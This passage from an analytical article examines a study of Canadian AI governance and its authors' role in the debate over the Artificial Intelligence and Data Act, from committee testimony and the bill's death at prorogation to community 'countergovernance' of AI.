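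A council close to the prime minister could help federal departments work together, but it is less likely to unify the country's approach. The government describes its members as researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants and international experts, and does not mention provincial governments or unions. Two members, the economist Ajay Agrawal and the investor Patrick Pichette, also served on the 2025 task force. According to ISED, the council will work alongside the general AI advisory council created in 2019 and a separate group on AI safety, which brings the number of federal advisory bodies on AI to three. Ministers and their departments remain responsible for policy, and the council cannot require provinces to adopt common rules.

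## What part have the study and its authors played in Canadian policy debate?

The study has had little visible influence on Canadian policy. Searches of parliamentary and government documents found no citations of it, although a committee report could still contain one. Its authors have been more prominent, mostly as critics of AIDA, but their main interventions came before the study was published. Attard-Frost sent the parliamentary committee examining the bill a brief ten months before publication, and Brandusescu testified four months before.

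### Who has used the study

Academic use is easier to find. In their 2026 paper on the federal AI Register, Das and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that Canada invests heavily in private-sector AI while its oversight is weak and decentralized. They cite two other works for the same point, including the article by Brandusescu and Sieber, and their analysis of the register does not depend on any of the three. The study supports only part of the claim, since a count of initiatives cannot show whether oversight is weak.

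This citation does not show that the study has reached far beyond its authors' circle, because Christelle Tessono, a co-author of the register paper, campaigned against AIDA alongside Attard-Frost and Brandusescu.

Attard-Frost presented the study and its seven recommendations to public servants at OPS Finance Day, an Ontario Public Service event. CIFAR lists the study among her relevant publications as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Neither the presentation nor the listing shows that a government acted on the study.

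*Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, a report by the Canadian team of the international Shaping AI project, covers 2011 to 2022 and also finds that Canadian AI governance focuses on economic and industrial policy. Members of the team wrote about their research in The Conversation in the same month that the study came out, so they probably reached this view independently. Their report therefore supports the study's main finding but does not show that the study influenced other researchers.

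### The interviews with officials and experts

Attard-Frost and Lyons also interviewed 20 government leaders and subject matter experts between February and July 2023 for their dataset, *Canada's national artificial intelligence governance system* (2024). Some participants led public-sector AI governance initiatives, and the others were experts from companies, universities and civil society.

The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and arrived at 610 topics in 11 dimensions. The dimensions include the actors involved, their resources and networks, the rules they work under, how they evaluate initiatives, and where they see room for improvement. For most dimensions, the dataset records how often each topic came up in the interviews. For actors, resources and networks, it lists every one that participants mentioned.

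*AI governance systems*, a paper the pair published in 2024, presents a related "multi-scale" framework. A governance system in this sense includes initiatives, the people and organizations behind them, and the connections between them. Attard-Frost's research covers international, national, organizational and community governance.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in a review of web pages. A standards programme's website might describe its aims and budget, while the official running it could explain which departments it depends on, whether it has enough staff and what has gone wrong. These details matter for two of the challenges in the study, evaluating outcomes and unifying the national approach.

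Twenty people cannot represent everyone involved, and a topic that comes up often is not necessarily important. Leaders of initiatives also have reasons to speak well of them. Workers and communities affected by AI had no separate participant group, though some of the civil society experts may have spoken about their concerns.

Attard-Frost and Brandusescu have since gone further into areas where the study found few initiatives or could show little. Attard-Frost co-wrote a 2025 report on Canadian innovation policy, techno-nationalism and jobs for the University of Essex's *Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work*. In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, Brandusescu (2025) argues that large technology companies steer AI governance whether they regulate themselves or governments regulate them. A list of public initiatives, sorted by type and area,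 would not reveal this influence. She also warns of a shift from governance of AI to governance by AI, in which the technology automates jobs.

### The dispute over AIDA

The government held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it in June 2022, according to Brandusescu and Sieber. The Digital Charter round tables had taken place four years earlier, before any federal bill dealt with AI. The act surprised many Canadian AI researchers and practitioners.

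ISED held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 afterwards, but they were by invitation only, and just nine, about 3 percent, were with members of civil society. Brandusescu and Sieber take these figures from a preliminary analysis by the researcher Andrew Clement. The figures cover the whole bill, including its privacy provisions, so they don't measure how much time each group spent discussing AI.

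Artists were among the first to organize. In April 2023, 63 artists, creators and other residents of Canada signed an open letter to the minister responsible for ISED. That June, in *Generative AI Systems*, Attard-Frost (2023) told the House of Commons industry committee that AI companies were using artists' work without permission or payment. One of her examples was the Toronto artist Sam Yang, who found that people had used AI systems to make derivative images from as many as 300 of his works. The AI platform Civitai had run a contest to build a system that could imitate him.

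She recommended removing AIDA from the legislative agenda until the government had properly consulted the public. She thought a later version should let regulators investigate non-profit as well as for-profit bodies, ban particular uses, and order companies to delete data or systems. It should also require independent oversight and regular public consultation.

The disagreement was partly about speed. AIDA left much to later regulations so that governments could respond faster as the technology changed. Attard-Frost replied that drafting a law without the people it was meant to protect would slow the law down, because the government would lack information and support. The bill had already reached an impasse in April 2023, when the minister called an "emergency meeting" of his AI advisory council.

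She was right that the process would be slow, but this does not prove her explanation, since a more detailed bill would also have given critics more to dispute.

Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons were a small part of the opposition to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, counts 137 witnesses and 113 briefs in the committee's study of the bill. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to rebuild the bill around human, labour and privacy rights. Amnesty International and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund thought the bill did too little for racialized communities, women and gender minorities. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations on the draft.

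### Could ISED both promote and regulate AI?

Brandusescu raised a more institutional objection with the committee, based on a brief she wrote with Sieber. Under AIDA, ISED would have regulated the industry it was supposed to promote. The proposed AI and Data Commissioner would not have solved the problem, since the minister who headed ISED would have appointed the commissioner and decided the office's powers.

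Brandusescu and Sieber compare this with nuclear power, where agencies with both roles are a well-known case of regulatory failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that the bodies that assess safety, set standards and check compliance be independent. Brandusescu and Sieber also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry.

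They propose that other departments lead the drafting and that a separate body monitor compliance. Independent auditors would test AI systems and be paid from a trust to which companies contribute part of their profits. Companies would also post bonds to cover any harm they cause, as mining companies do for cleaning up waste.

The argument about the commissioner is the most convincing part, because it concerns powers written into the bill. The claim that a department with both jobs will "inevitably" favour promotion is harder to support. The nuclear comparison shows that the danger is real, but not what ISED would have done.

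Attard-Frost also wanted independent oversight but was less opposed to a role for ISED. Her brief recommended giving federal institutions, including ISED, more resources for AI policy. Her position is compatible with Brandusescu's if ISED develops policy and another body enforces the law, though Brandusescu also wanted ISED out of the redrafting.

### The case for passing the bill

The government argued that public trust would help the digital economy grow. In November 2023 it responded to some of the criticism by proposing amendments that would make AIDA's scope, requirements and regulatory powers more specific. Attard-Frost thought the amendments were inadequate and came too late.

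On December 7, 2023, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard opposing views of the amended bill (*Evidence Number 102*, 2023). Brandusescu asked for a redraft that would cover the public sector, including national security and law enforcement agencies, and protect workers and whistle-blowers. Bianca Wylie, a partner at the consultancy Digital Public, wanted the committee to strike AIDA from Bill C-27. She argued that a single law could not sensibly cover uses as different as medicine, restaurants and bus routes.

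Alexandre Shee, a lawyer and executive at a multinational AI company, wanted Parliament to pass AIDA with significant further amendments. He estimated that collecting, labelling and preparing data makes up 80 percent of the work in AI, and said the bill failed to regulate this part. He cited a 15-year-old in Pakistan who was paid as little as one cent per task to help train AI models. Shee proposed that companies disclose how they obtain and label data, much as a recent Canadian law requires disclosures about forced and child labour in supply chains.

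Brandusescu was also concerned about data workers, and she and Shee disagreed mainly about how to address the harm. Shee thought self-regulation was failing and that an amended AIDA could start to fix the problem. Brandusescu thought the bill needed a new drafting process, partly because the existing one had excluded many labour and civil society groups.

Ashley Casovan, who had led work on the first version of the federal directive on automated decisions, defended AIDA's flexible design on more practical grounds. She told the committee that a perfect law covering every effect of AI would be difficult to write, and that standards could help AIDA keep up with the technology. She was also pleased that the amendments included the directive.

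Supporters could also point to problems with having no law. After the bill died, the internet policy group TCIS (2025) wrote that Canada still had no risk-based framework for high-impact AI and reported that companies were reluctant to make major AI investments without clear rules. This is industry testimony, not a measurement of lost investment, but it challenges the idea that only AI's critics wanted regulation.

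### Did the opposition stop the bill?

AIDA died on January 6, 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished bills. According to Brandusescu and Sieber, 25 other bills died with Bill C-27, so the immediate cause had nothing to do with AI.

Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Countergovernance*, make the more limited claim that resistance "helped stall" AIDA in committee until prorogation ended it. They describe a campaign of open letters, briefs, media work and alternative proposals, with testimony from Brandusescu and co-author Tessono. The bill had by then been in committee for more than 20 months, and that delay needs explaining.

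Some evidence supports their claim. Critics persuaded the government that the bill needed amending, and the amendments led to further demands for time. The Canadian Union of Public Employees, for example, asked the committee to let people analyse the amendments before proceeding. Other parties and industry supported parts of the privacy legislation in Bill C-27, which suggests that AIDA was one of the main obstacles to the package.

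But businesses also criticized AIDA, and the government caused some of the delay. It had combined three acts in one bill, and the minister unexpectedly announced amendments orally at one of the committee's first meetings on the bill. In her January 2025 article, Attard-Frost also blamed the bill's unclear scope, limited public participation and a "now-imploding" government.

The campaign probably contributed to the delay, but it's hard to say how much. Its members were judging their own success, and members of Parliament might have noticed many of the same flaws without them. Committee members' accounts of why they did not finish would be better evidence.

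The critics got only part of what they wanted. AIDA never became law, but the government did not replace it with the broader law Brandusescu had asked for. AI for All relies instead on narrower laws and voluntary measures.

### AI countergovernance

Attard-Frost sees the campaign as an example of AI countergovernance, her term for communities and workers organizing to resist AI governance that does not serve them. In her interview with Hendrix, she explained that scholars first used "countergovernance" for one state's response to another's decisions. Researchers who study public participation, including Rikki John Dean, later applied it to citizens who oppose the state.

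Countergovernance tries to change how the organization behind an AI system makes decisions, whereas participatory AI often gives affected people a say in how the system is designed. Attard-Frost suggests people start by talking about what they want from AI and what worries them, then investigate the existing rules, build awareness and oppose systems or organizations that could harm them.

Countergovernance also goes further than the study's recommendations, under which officials would work more directly with the public but still decide when and how people take part. Communities can practise countergovernance without an invitation from officials, and can use it to reject an AI system altogether. In her 2024 slides, Attard-Frost moves from the seven recommendations to imagining AI governance "outside of industry & the state".

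Besides AIDA, she discusses three cases:

- **Project Maven.** Google employees protested against a military AI contract in 2018, and some resigned. Google dropped the contract but has since worked with the military again.
- **Sidewalk Toronto.** Residents opposed a "smart city" district planned by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. The company cancelled it in May 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty from the pandemic, though many observers thought the opposition was also important.
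- **The Hollywood strikes.** American writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won some limits on its use.

The strikes are the clearest success, because the unions could withhold their labour and put the results in a contract. Sidewalk Toronto is more like AIDA. It already faced strong opposition when an outside event ended it, so the effect of the opposition is hard to isolate. Project Maven shows that even a clear victory may not last.

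Attard-Frost also counts rules that professions and workplaces make for themselves. The Canadian Bar Association, the College of Physicians & Surgeons of Manitoba and the Elementary Teachers' Federation of Ontario have all produced rules or guidelines on AI. Such groups know their own work well and can act without waiting for Parliament. However, many local rules could make Canadian AI governance less unified, and the study recommends making it more unified. Each group's authority is also limited. A teachers' union can influence how schools use AI, but has no authority over a bank that uses AI to decide whether a teacher gets a loan.
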